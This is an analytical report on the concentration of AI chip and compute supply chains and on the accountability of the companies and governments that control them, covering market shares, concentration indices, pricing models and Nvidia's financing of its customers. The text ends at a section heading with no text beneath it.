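# Accountability of the companies and governments that control AI chip and compute supply

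## The AI chip supply chain, and what accountability means

Companies train and run advanced AI models on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in large data centres. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can share it, but a chip is a physical object that its maker or owner can withhold from a customer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this property excludability and add that a small number of actors dominate several steps in making AI chips. A few firms, and the governments with authority over them, therefore decide who gets compute and on what terms. They are accountable if someone can make them explain those decisions and face consequences for them.

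### One accelerator, from design software to a rented server

The B300 is an AI accelerator, a chip for AI calculations, from the American company Nvidia, which designs and sells its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. Designing an advanced chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey of the industry for competition officials. Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the circuits and simulate them before production. Cadence and Synopsys are the main suppliers of this software. Arm licenses ready-made circuit blocks that designers fit into their own layouts.

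A new design software company needs more than good programmers, because the existing firms develop their tools with the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Still, control over design software may be one of the weaker forms of control in the supply chain. Lin argues in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from about 2021, that software and licensed designs cross borders more easily than machines do, and that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design logic chips despite the American lead in the tools.

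Competing with Nvidia itself is harder. Developers program Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a software environment that has in effect become the industry standard, so a rival has to match the chips and persuade developers to switch software. AMD, the nearest competitor, has struggled to catch up, and Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year. Google and Amazon have designed their own accelerators but have typically offered them only through their own cloud services.

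To turn the design into silicon, a foundry needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. Nikon and Canon, the other two major lithography firms, never brought one to market. An EUV machine produces its light by firing lasers at microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and steers the light with mirrors because most materials, including ordinary lenses, absorb it. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that a machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers.

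China's effort gives the best available measure of how long replacement takes, since its government has both the money and a pressing reason to try. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to put their anchor estimate for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. A prototype in Shenzhen can generate EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* (October 2026), which relays reporting by The Korea Herald and Reuters. These dates differ partly because a machine that can make a first working chip still needs much more development before a factory can run it all day. ASML and its partners spent more than twenty years on the light source alone. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex claims a little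 over 15 watts from its light source, while commercial systems need roughly 500.

TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for the B300. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many chips and components AI companies consume, traces the chip's remaining stages in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It estimates that TSMC makes the logic die, the part that does the calculating, about 16 weeks before shipment. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a new plant takes years to build and earns back its cost only at very large scale. A plant also needs much more equipment than ASML's machines. Lin points to the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, which come almost entirely from two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron.

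A logic die needs a fast supply of data to be useful. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides it from stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. A fourth maker would have to finance factories on their scale while also keeping up with rapid changes in the product. New generations of HBM now follow one another so quickly that, according to the OECD, it has reportedly been hard to keep industry standards up to date.

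Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and TSMC does this step too. Its process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025. It eased as TSMC added capacity, which took about a year, a short time for this industry. Customers got more chips but still had to get them from TSMC.

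Server makers then build the finished accelerators into racks, and most AI developers rent time on them, mainly from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These services are called "public cloud" because anyone may in principle become a customer, but the providers are private, for-profit companies. Control of this last step can be a bottleneck even where someone else owns the chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Newcomers have entered the market, including CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and little else. But Nvidia invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032, so CoreWeave depends on the dominant chip supplier. The need for sites and electricity slows other entrants.

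### When a step becomes a bottleneck

A step in the supply chain is a bottleneck only if buyers cannot do without it and cannot replace its supplier within the time that matters to them. Having few suppliers is not enough. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on supply chain concentration, builds on much the same idea when he treats each layer as a single step for which a user has no substitute.

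Wafer handlers pass the first test but fail the second. No chip factory works without them, and most were made in Japan, according to Lin's data. But the technology is relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make some, so they could probably make more if Japanese supply stopped. EUV lithography passes both tests on almost any timescale. For most other steps, the result depends on how long a company or government can wait. An AI company that must train its next model this year cannot wait for a new memory factory, while a government with a fifteen-year plan might be able to. The company or government that decides who gets access to a step that passes both tests is its bottleneck holder. A step can have two bottleneck holders. For EUV lithography, ASML sells the machines and the Dutch government decides whether they may be exported.

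Concentrated control is dangerous in three ways. The first is supply failure, which can happen without anyone intending harm. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Akimitsu argues that the real threat in such markets is losing an input altogether, because most upstream inputs make up so little of the final cost that a price rise barely matters. This is convincing for gallium, which chipmakers use in small amounts, but less so for HBM, which by the end of 2025 accounted for about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers spent on chip components.

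Market abuse means using control of a needed input to exploit customers or harm rivals. Here it usually takes the form of foreclosure, in which a firm uses that control to shut competitors out of another market. A large cloud company that also develops AI models has both the opportunity and a motive to do this, because it sells computing to its own competitors. The OECD describes a common arrangement in which a cloud company invests billions in an AI developer and the developer agrees to use the investor's cloud. In November 2024, for example, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner. Such a deal is not abusive in itself, but it would become foreclosure if the investor used it to deprive other developers of computing or to keep rival clouds from winning customers.

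The remaining danger is political domination, where a holder can impose its will on people who have no say in its decisions. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New American export controls then nearly closed that market. Samsung lost sales and Chinese companies lost a source of memory because of a rule that neither South Korea nor China had made. American officials justify their chip controls on grounds of national security, and they may be right about the threat. The power to impose such controls is still a risk, because it could be used as easily for a bad purpose as for a good one.

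### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum (here, an overseer). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the overseer can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens offers this definition, which an observer can check, in place of the everyday use of "accountable" as something close to a compliment. He complains that the word has become a catch-all for good intentions.

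The last element, the possibility of a sanction, was disputed because some scholars would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. An overseer that never fines anyone may still count, as long as a sanction is possible. The overseer also does not have to impose the sanction itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot enforce its findings, but it can hand them to a parliament that can.

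Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, start from a similar core of standards, judgement and sanctions, but add that both sides must generally recognise the standards and the overseer's right to apply them. This condition is hard to meet in a supply chain that crosses so many borders. A Korean memory maker may obey an American export rule because the consequences of disobeying would be too severe. On Grant and Keohane's view, that is coercion and does not show that the company owes Washington an account of its actions.

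They also distinguish accountability from the restraint that comes from needing other people's cooperation. This restraint is common in the chip industry. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American designers depend on Asian factories, the factories on foreign equipment, and the equipment makers on specialised parts from abroad. Such mutual dependence can restrain a company quite effectively, but it protects those who have bargaining power, and a start-up waiting for accelerators has very little.

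Shareholders can question a company's board and replace it, so the company does answer to them. But Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders, because they share in the gain. Traditions differ on who has the right to demand an account from those with power. One gives it to the people who entrusted them with that power, and another to the people their decisions affect. For Nvidia, the people who entrusted it with power are mainly its investors, while those its decisions affect include every developer who needs its chips.

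Transparency alone is not accountability either. If a cloud company published its waiting list every morning, it would only be informing people unless a particular overseer could question the order of the names and act on the answer. A promise to treat all customers fairly, even a sincere one, is also not enough, because the company alone judges whether it kept the promise. Control is a broader concept than accountability. A government that requires an export licence before a sale directs the seller in advance, but the seller gives no account of its past conduct, and so far neither does the government.

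Even a determined overseer may struggle to work out whom to question. If a developer cannot rent accelerators, the cloud company may blame a shortage of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia may blame a shortage of memory. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. He is writing about large public organisations, where an overseer can at least summon the person in charge, but no one is in charge of a whole supply chain of separate companies in several countries.

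### Private or public, answerable or not

Who owns a bottleneck holder and whether it must answer to anyone are separate questions, and together they give four cases.

Suppose a memory maker serves one customer ahead of another during a shortage. The company, though private, is answerable for that decision if a regulator can demand the allocation records, question the managers, rule on their conduct and fine the company. It is not answerable for the decision if the customer served later has no contract term, court or regulator to turn to. Public opinion will seldom hold it to account instead, because most companies in this chain sell to other companies, and Grant and Keohane find that reputation restrains firms with famous consumer brands better than anonymous ones.

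An export office is public and answerable if it must give reasons for a refusal, parliament can question its minister, and courts can overturn its decisions. But it still matters to whom the office answers. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, describe Dutch rules that required ASML to get government approval before repairing certain machines already in Chinese factories. Dutch voters can remove the government that sets such a rule, but a Chinese chipmaker with a broken machine cannot. Grant and Keohane make the general point that democracies answer to their own citizens, which can work against foreigners affected by their policies.

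A government that controls supply and is accountable to no one can refuse to supply others without giving anyone a reason. China's control of gallium comes close to this, since foreign buyers have no vote there and Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out. Grant and Keohane argue that autocracies that need little from the rest of the world are very hard to hold to account. China needs a good deal from other countries, so they can bargain with it over supply, but this restrains China through mutual need rather than accountability.

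Public ownership does not by itself make a holder accountable. It changes who appoints the managers and who may give them orders. Other institutions determine whether the managers, or the ministers behind them, must explain themselves to someone with power over them. State ownership can even remove an overseer. When Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted public bodies from the criminal liability that private companies generally faced. There is little evidence comparing public and private bodies. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 One World Trust rating of six multinational firms, seven non-governmental organisations and five intergovernmental bodies, which applied the same criteria to all of them and found no significant difference between the groups. The rating covered only eighteen organisations and no national governments, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that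 public bodies are more accountable than private ones.

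## How concentrated each step of the supply chain is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share of a market and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's percentage share, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n suppliers. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. Three equal suppliers score 3,333, but three with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent score 6,600.

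HBM is a convenient example because it has only three suppliers. In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57 per cent of the market, Samsung 22 and Micron 21, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). The squares of these shares are 3,249, 484 and 441, which add up to an index of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4.

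The index can change a lot in a year. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it fell from 4,762 to about 3,900 as Samsung's share rose from 15 to 33 per cent and SK Hynix's fell from 64 to 50, though buyers still had the same three suppliers. Market researchers also revise their figures, so small differences in the index mean little. In *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, LaPedus reported Counterpoint's original split for the third quarter of 2025 as 57, 22 and 21 per cent. Counterpoint now gives 56, 23 and 21, which lowers the index for that quarter by almost 70 points.

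### Scores from cloud computing to lithography

Akimitsu measures the main steps of the chain on this scale. His values are as of July 2026 and are based mostly on 2025 market data. The last column and the lower bound for accelerators are calculated from his figures.

| Step | Largest suppliers' share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
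| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one firm) | not given; at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

American competition agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure is the only step in the table below that threshold, while advanced packaging scores 4.5 times the threshold. Design software is above it too, but would not have counted as highly concentrated under the agencies' 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500. The agencies use these thresholds to decide which mergers need scrutiny, so a high score does not mean that anyone broke the law. Akimitsu uses 1,800 only as a common reference point, and argues that competition authorities cannot reach the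 most concentrated suppliers anyway.

This working paper has a single author, and its figures vary in quality. The EUV score is reliable because ASML has no competitor. The packaging score is the square of TSMC's 90 per cent share, because Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that his sources do not list separately. Including them could add at most 100 points. For accelerators, he has only an analysts' estimate of the leading firm's share.

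The cloud score is the hardest to apply to AI because it uses revenue from all cloud infrastructure services, which includes servers a retailer rents for its website as well as accelerators a developer rents to train a model. Akimitsu labels it a proxy for this reason. A company's share of the cloud market could be much smaller or larger than its share of the AI capacity within it.

For some other steps he gives only a combined share, which can be misleading. For example, five firms make 90 per cent of silicon wafers. If they were equal in size, they would contribute only 1,620 points to the index, which is below the threshold, but the score would be far higher if one of them dominated. His figure of 92 per cent for the most advanced logic chips is the share made in Taiwan, so it measures dependence on a place and does not show how many companies there a buyer could choose between.

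### Who owns the chips, and who designed them

Epoch AI provides better evidence on AI capacity by estimating how many AI chips each large company owns. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter item puts the end-2025 figure closer to two-thirds but also reports a rise. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a particular job.

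Google is the largest owner, with the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. The other four together hold about 46 per cent. The HHI for ownership is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,700, depending on how that share is split among the four. This is also below the American threshold, so Akimitsu's cloud score may be roughly right on this point.

A developer looking for compute has less choice than that range suggests, because much of this capacity is not for rent. Google, for example, divides its chips between its own AI research, other internal uses and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on the five companies for their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than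 half. Regular estimates of use began only in September, with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covered five developers.

Ownership data also help show how much custom chips have reduced Nvidia's share. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own accelerators, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google owns a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, so its TPUs make up about 19 per cent of the total. Nvidia's share must therefore be below roughly 81 per cent, and lower still after subtracting the chips of AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

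This seems to conflict with the 86 per cent in the table. Both could be right if the analysts counted only sales to outside customers, since Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centres. Measured by capacity, Google has built a real alternative to Nvidia, but the 86 per cent probably better describes the market for a company that wants to buy accelerators and install them in its own building.

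Google is also an exception because the other four large owners still rely mainly on Nvidia. Amazon makes its own Trainium and Inferentia chips, while Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon. Epoch's estimates are for the end of 2025, so they don't show how much business Nvidia has lost since then.

Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, which would make Google compete directly with Nvidia for a major customer. It would also make Anthropic more dependent on a company that develops rival models. But more competition between chip designers does little to reduce concentration earlier in the supply chain. Custom accelerators also need HBM and advanced packaging, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia still depends on SK Hynix and TSMC.

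### A map of suppliers and customers

Market shares for each step don't show how the steps are linked. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record those links across the whole industry. They began with 36 developers of large AI models. For each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for each developer's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". A language model then read the resulting pages and listed every pair of organisations with a reported relationship, who supplied whom, and the type of relationship.

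The search produced more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. To check the extraction, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. They confirmed every detail they checked in 45 cases, found an error in one, and could not check the other four, sometimes because the page had disappeared.

The SpringRank method ranks organisations by giving suppliers higher scores than their customers as consistently as the data allow. Among organisations with at least 50 reported links, TSMC ranked furthest upstream, with a score of 1.60. US federal agencies scored −0.70, among the lowest, because they appear in the data mostly as buyers of AI products.

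TSMC's position fits what engineers know about the supply chain, but some of the others are odd. The chip company Groq and the cloud companies Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN all rank above Nvidia, and ASML is not in the top six even though TSMC needs its machines. The likely reason is that the search started from model developers, which do not buy lithography machines. Their chip and cloud deals get plenty of news coverage, while a contract between two equipment makers may never reach an English-language news site.

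A high rank also does not mean that a supplier is hard to replace, since a top-ranked company could have ten competitors. The low rank of the federal agencies is even easier to misread, because Cen and colleagues included only supply relationships between organisations in this ranking and left out regulation. An agency that buys chatbots and also decides which chips may be exported therefore appears only as a customer.

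The study calculates its own HHI, but its scores are not comparable with Akimitsu's because they are based on each company's share of reported relationships. A contract worth billions can count the same as a small pilot project. Companies dealing in compute and hardware score only 0.054, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale, but Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would give higher scores. Comparisons within the study are more useful. Hardware is more concentrated than models (360) or data (260), which agrees with Akimitsu's finding that concentration is greater further up the chain.

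The same data show why counting links cannot identify a bottleneck. Cen and colleagues divided the hardware network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. Nvidia had 165 and TSMC had 27. TSMC has few customers in other clusters because it sells to chip designers, but without it most of those designers would have no chips to sell.

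### Why concentration is not yet market power

A supplier has market power when it can profitably raise its price or worsen its terms, even if it loses some customers. A high HHI is a reason to suspect market power, but not proof of it. According to Akimitsu's summary, the economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that the reason for the rise has to be judged market by market. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned in the same year against inferring market power directly from a concentration figure.

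Shapiro's point applies to this industry. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped 25 leading AI and chip companies and concluded that concentration within each step came mainly from companies' own growth rather than from buying competitors. But a firm that won its customers fairly can still exploit them once they have no other supplier.

The HHI also depends on how broadly the market is defined. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 per cent of all DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21 and the Chinese company CXMT 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These shares give an HHI of about 2,800, well below the score for HBM alone. Akimitsu's narrower market is the better choice here because an accelerator designed for HBM cannot use ordinary memory instead, so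 CXMT's growth helps laptop makers long before it helps Nvidia.

Memory prices in 2026 provide a rough test of whether greater concentration brings higher prices, and they suggest that the index alone is a poor guide. In the second quarter, prices for HBM, the more concentrated product, were lower than a year earlier, while commodity DRAM prices surged, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Counterpoint attributes the fall in HBM prices to the older generation, HBM3E, losing value while its replacement was late. Long-term contracts also kept SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, from benefiting fully from the rise in commodity DRAM prices. This is only one quarter, and price is only one sign of power. With HBM sold out, a supplier could still favour one customer over another without charging anyone more.

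Large buyers also have some bargaining power. Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, so losing even one would hurt the company. Google and Amazon have also shown they can design their own accelerators. A start-up that wants a few hundred chips has neither advantage, so Nvidia's 86 per cent share can give it a great deal of power over the start-up but only modest power over Google.

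## How control of a scarce input becomes power

Whoever controls a scarce input can use that position most simply by charging more. They can also choose whom to serve, make customers take a second product, deny supply to a rival, buy stakes in their customers, and learn what those customers are planning. How far they can go depends on what the customer would lose without the input.

### Charging more

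Suppose computing costs nothing to produce and demand for it is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity sold. A single firm that controls the whole supply chain earns a profit of (100 − Q)Q, which peaks at 2,500 when the firm sells 50 units at a price of 50.

Suppose that a chip maker without competitors sells to a cloud company without competitors. If the chip maker charges w per unit, the cloud company earns (100 − Q − w)Q and does best by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The chip maker therefore earns w(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 50. The cloud company then sells 25 units at 75 each. The chip maker earns 1,250 and the cloud company 625, for a total of 1,875. Compared with the single-firm case, customers pay 50% more per unit for half as many units, and the two firms together earn 25% less.

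Economists call this double marginalization, because each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Akimitsu traces the result to the economist Joseph Spengler, who published it in 1950. With a third monopolist in the chain, customers get only 12.5 units at 87.50, and the combined profit falls to about 1,094. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia form a chain much like this one.

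A real chip maker and cloud company probably earn more together than they do in the model, because they can agree on quantities as well as prices. If they sign a contract for 50 units, they can share the full profit of 2,500. The result is also a weak argument for mergers, because although a merged firm charges less than two monopolists in sequence, competing firms with no costs would charge next to nothing.

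Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to produce. Gross margin leaves out research, a large expense for a chip designer, but Nvidia still kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue after research and all other operating expenses. Some of that profit is surely the reward for a better product, but the margin alone can't show how much.

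Price can also understate the strength of a supplier's position. ASML has a monopoly on EUV lithography machines but could charge much higher margins, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an interview-based study by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute.

### What the buyer would lose

For a cheap input, even an enormous price rise may do little harm. Akimitsu shows why with the input's share of a product's cost:

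θ = px / C

An input's share of a product's cost is θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the amount used in one unit of the product, and C is the cost of that unit. When the input's price rises by 1 per cent, the product's cost rises by θ per cent. If the input makes up a fifth of the cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price adds 2 per cent to the product's cost.

If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a product's cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds at most 0.9 per cent to that cost, and the manufacturer may find a way to use less of it. A similar rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have a much larger effect, because HBM accounts for most of what the leading American chip designers spend on components.

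If the 0.1 per cent input disappears altogether, the manufacturer has nothing to sell. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat of companies whose suppliers were hit by natural disasters. These companies suffered large losses, mostly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

A supplier's leverage over a buyer is the buyer's loss from going without the input, minus the price of the input. Suppose a chip factory would lose $10 million without a shipment of gallium that costs $10,000. If the supplier refuses to deliver, the factory saves the $10,000 but is still $9.99 million worse off, so it should give in to any demand that costs it less than that.

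A supplier's leverage over a buyer is what the input is worth to the buyer minus its price, because the supplier can't collect the same value twice. If gallium is worth $10 million to a factory and the supplier charges that much, the factory would be no worse off without it and could ignore any further demand. A low price leaves more room for other demands, such as exclusive purchasing or a political concession. This is one reason China could put pressure on foreign chipmakers with gallium, which accounts for very little of their costs.

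The loss also depends on the buyer's best alternative. Google can run much of its work on its own accelerators, so if Nvidia stopped supplying it, it would lose less than an equally large company that had none. A stockpile reduces the loss too, until it runs out.

### Who gets served in a shortage

A supplier that keeps its price below what buyers would pay will have more orders than it can fill, so it decides which customers wait. It may keep the price low because long-term contracts fix it, or because it wants its customers to stay after the shortage ends. A place near the front of the queue then becomes valuable, as it did for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

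In February 2026 Nvidia claimed to have enough supply to meet demand for its current and next generation of products through 2027, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA Blowout Earnings Still Raise Questions* (2026). Six months later it forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for its 2028 fiscal year. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* reported that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called this figure "constrained" because there was too little memory on the market. Even as the largest buyer, Nvidia could not get all the memory it wanted.

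Nvidia responded by ordering further ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it bought memory for several years to come, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The $111 billion increase was almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. These orders give memory makers a reason to build factories, but until those factories open, AMD, Google and smaller designers can't buy the memory Nvidia has reserved. Public accounts of the shortage contain little about how the memory makers ranked their customers, so it is hard to tell who lost out.

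Nvidia has acknowledged giving its chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). This seems a sensible way to keep chips from sitting idle, but it tends to favour established customers, because a company can use chips quickly only if it already has a building, electricity and money. Nvidia also makes the judgement itself, and a customer who has to wait can't easily check it.

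There is some evidence that Nvidia doesn't simply serve its biggest customers first. The investor Tunguz found that the largest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 59 to 55 per cent. For the first time, most of the growth came from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. An unnamed source who has worked on AI infrastructure told Fortune that Nvidia's main motive is to avoid becoming a maker of interchangeable, low-margin hardware. If a few very large customers bought nearly all its chips, they could push its prices down. That motive is plausible, but the revenue shares could also have shifted because the neoclouds were growing faster.

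### Tying and foreclosure

Tying means selling a scarce product only to customers who also buy another one. Suppose an accelerator is worth $50,000 to a developer, who pays $30,000 for it. If the seller also requires the developer to buy its networking equipment, the developer should agree even if that equipment costs up to $20,000 more than a rival's. American antitrust officials have asked whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to buyers of its complete systems, but their inquiry does not establish that it did.

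Economists of the Chicago school objected that tying gains the seller nothing, because the seller could charge $50,000 for the accelerator and let the developer buy networking anywhere. The objection is sound, but it assumes the seller is free to raise the price. A seller that has fixed its prices in long contracts, or worries about how a large increase would look, may find tying easier. Tying can also benefit the seller later. If enough customers buy the tied equipment, independent makers of networking gear may lose the scale they need, and a new accelerator company will then struggle to find networking equipment for its chips.

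Foreclosure is when a supplier gives up sales to weaken a competitor. Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, as summarised by Akimitsu, describe it as the way a firm that controls a bottleneck gains power over the markets that depend on it. For example, a cloud company might earn $20 million from renting accelerators to an AI developer whose models take $50 million of profit away from the cloud company's own models. If the cloud company refused to rent, it would give up $20 million and gain $50 million.

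A cloud company gains from refusing compute to a competing developer only if the developer can't get it elsewhere. If the developer can move to another cloud, the company loses the revenue and still has the competitor. A shortage makes refusal more tempting because other clouds are full and another customer will gladly take the unused capacity. The company can also delay access instead of refusing it outright. A three-month delay can ruin a training schedule, and it looks much like an ordinary delay.

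### Financing the customers

Many companies that want Nvidia's chips can't afford them, so Nvidia has begun to finance these buyers. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). Its stakes in private companies were worth $65.5 billion by then, up from $22 billion in January, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026), though part of the increase came from higher valuations.

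Nvidia also promises to pay some customers' bills if they can't, which could cost it up to $118 billion. Most of that, $105 billion, is for a data-centre campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease nine buildings for 20 years each. Each guarantee begins only when its building is ready for use, and the first should start in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had paid nothing on the guarantees by November 2026, ABC Color reported.

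With some exceptions, the Ohio campus will hold only Nvidia equipment. A rival chip designer may therefore be unable to compete for most of that space for two decades. The effect on the rival is similar to foreclosure, although Nvidia hasn't refused to supply anyone and OpenAI gets a campus it might not otherwise have been able to finance.

Critics call these arrangements circular financing because Nvidia's money comes back to it as orders. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse the company of "generating their own demand". He added that a downturn would hurt Nvidia through both lower sales and falling share values. Fortune (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, responded to the charge in August by saying "We see it differently". She argued that the leading AI developers have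 plenty of customers and lack only compute. She also said these developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat*.

Both sides may be right, at different times. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 of shares in a developer, which spends the money on Nvidia's products. At its current gross margin, Nvidia spends about $25 making those products, so the shares in effect cost it about $25. This is the bargain the critics have in mind. But during a shortage, another customer would have bought the same chips with its own money, so the shares cost Nvidia the full $100 and its total sales are no higher. For now, the financing probably affects who gets the chips more than it increases demand for them.

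The guarantees could work differently because they start in fiscal 2029, when the memory shortage may be over. If chips are plentiful by then, Nvidia will be supporting demand when it needs the orders.

Nvidia's investment choices also influence other investors. The company took part in 105 funding rounds in 2026, often as the largest investor. Umesh Padval, a venture capitalist, told reporters that everyone felt safe when Nvidia was among the shareholders, according to Infobae. He thought that traditional funds might hesitate or pause deals without it. A start-up that Nvidia turns down may therefore lose other investors' money as well as Nvidia's, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

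### How much Nvidia has put into OpenAI

Reports of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI range from $20 billion to $100 billion, largely because some describe plans and others describe an agreed purchase. The $100 billion figure comes from a letter of intent. Huang later called it "never a commitment", according to press coverage that Cen and colleagues collected. Another article in their data, from February 2026, reported that Nvidia was close to investing roughly $20 billion.

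Nvidia's deal with OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Blasting News' *Nvidia raddoppia gli investimenti in startup* (2026) calls this sum a commitment, while finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026) says OpenAI received it.

Nvidia had probably paid OpenAI only part of the $30 billion by July 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported net additions of $31.0 billion to all its private shareholdings in the six months to 26 July 2026, including $13.1 billion in the last three months. That leaves about $18 billion for the first three, so Nvidia can't have paid OpenAI in full by April unless large sales of other stakes hid part of the payment. If it had paid in full by July, only about $1 billion, again net of sales, would remain for every other private company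 it backed. Nvidia may have paid the rest in the autumn.

The Ohio guarantee is separate from the shareholding and has also shrunk. Dina reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026) that Nvidia's planned backing for OpenAI fell from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI failed to meet its obligations.

### Knowing what customers plan

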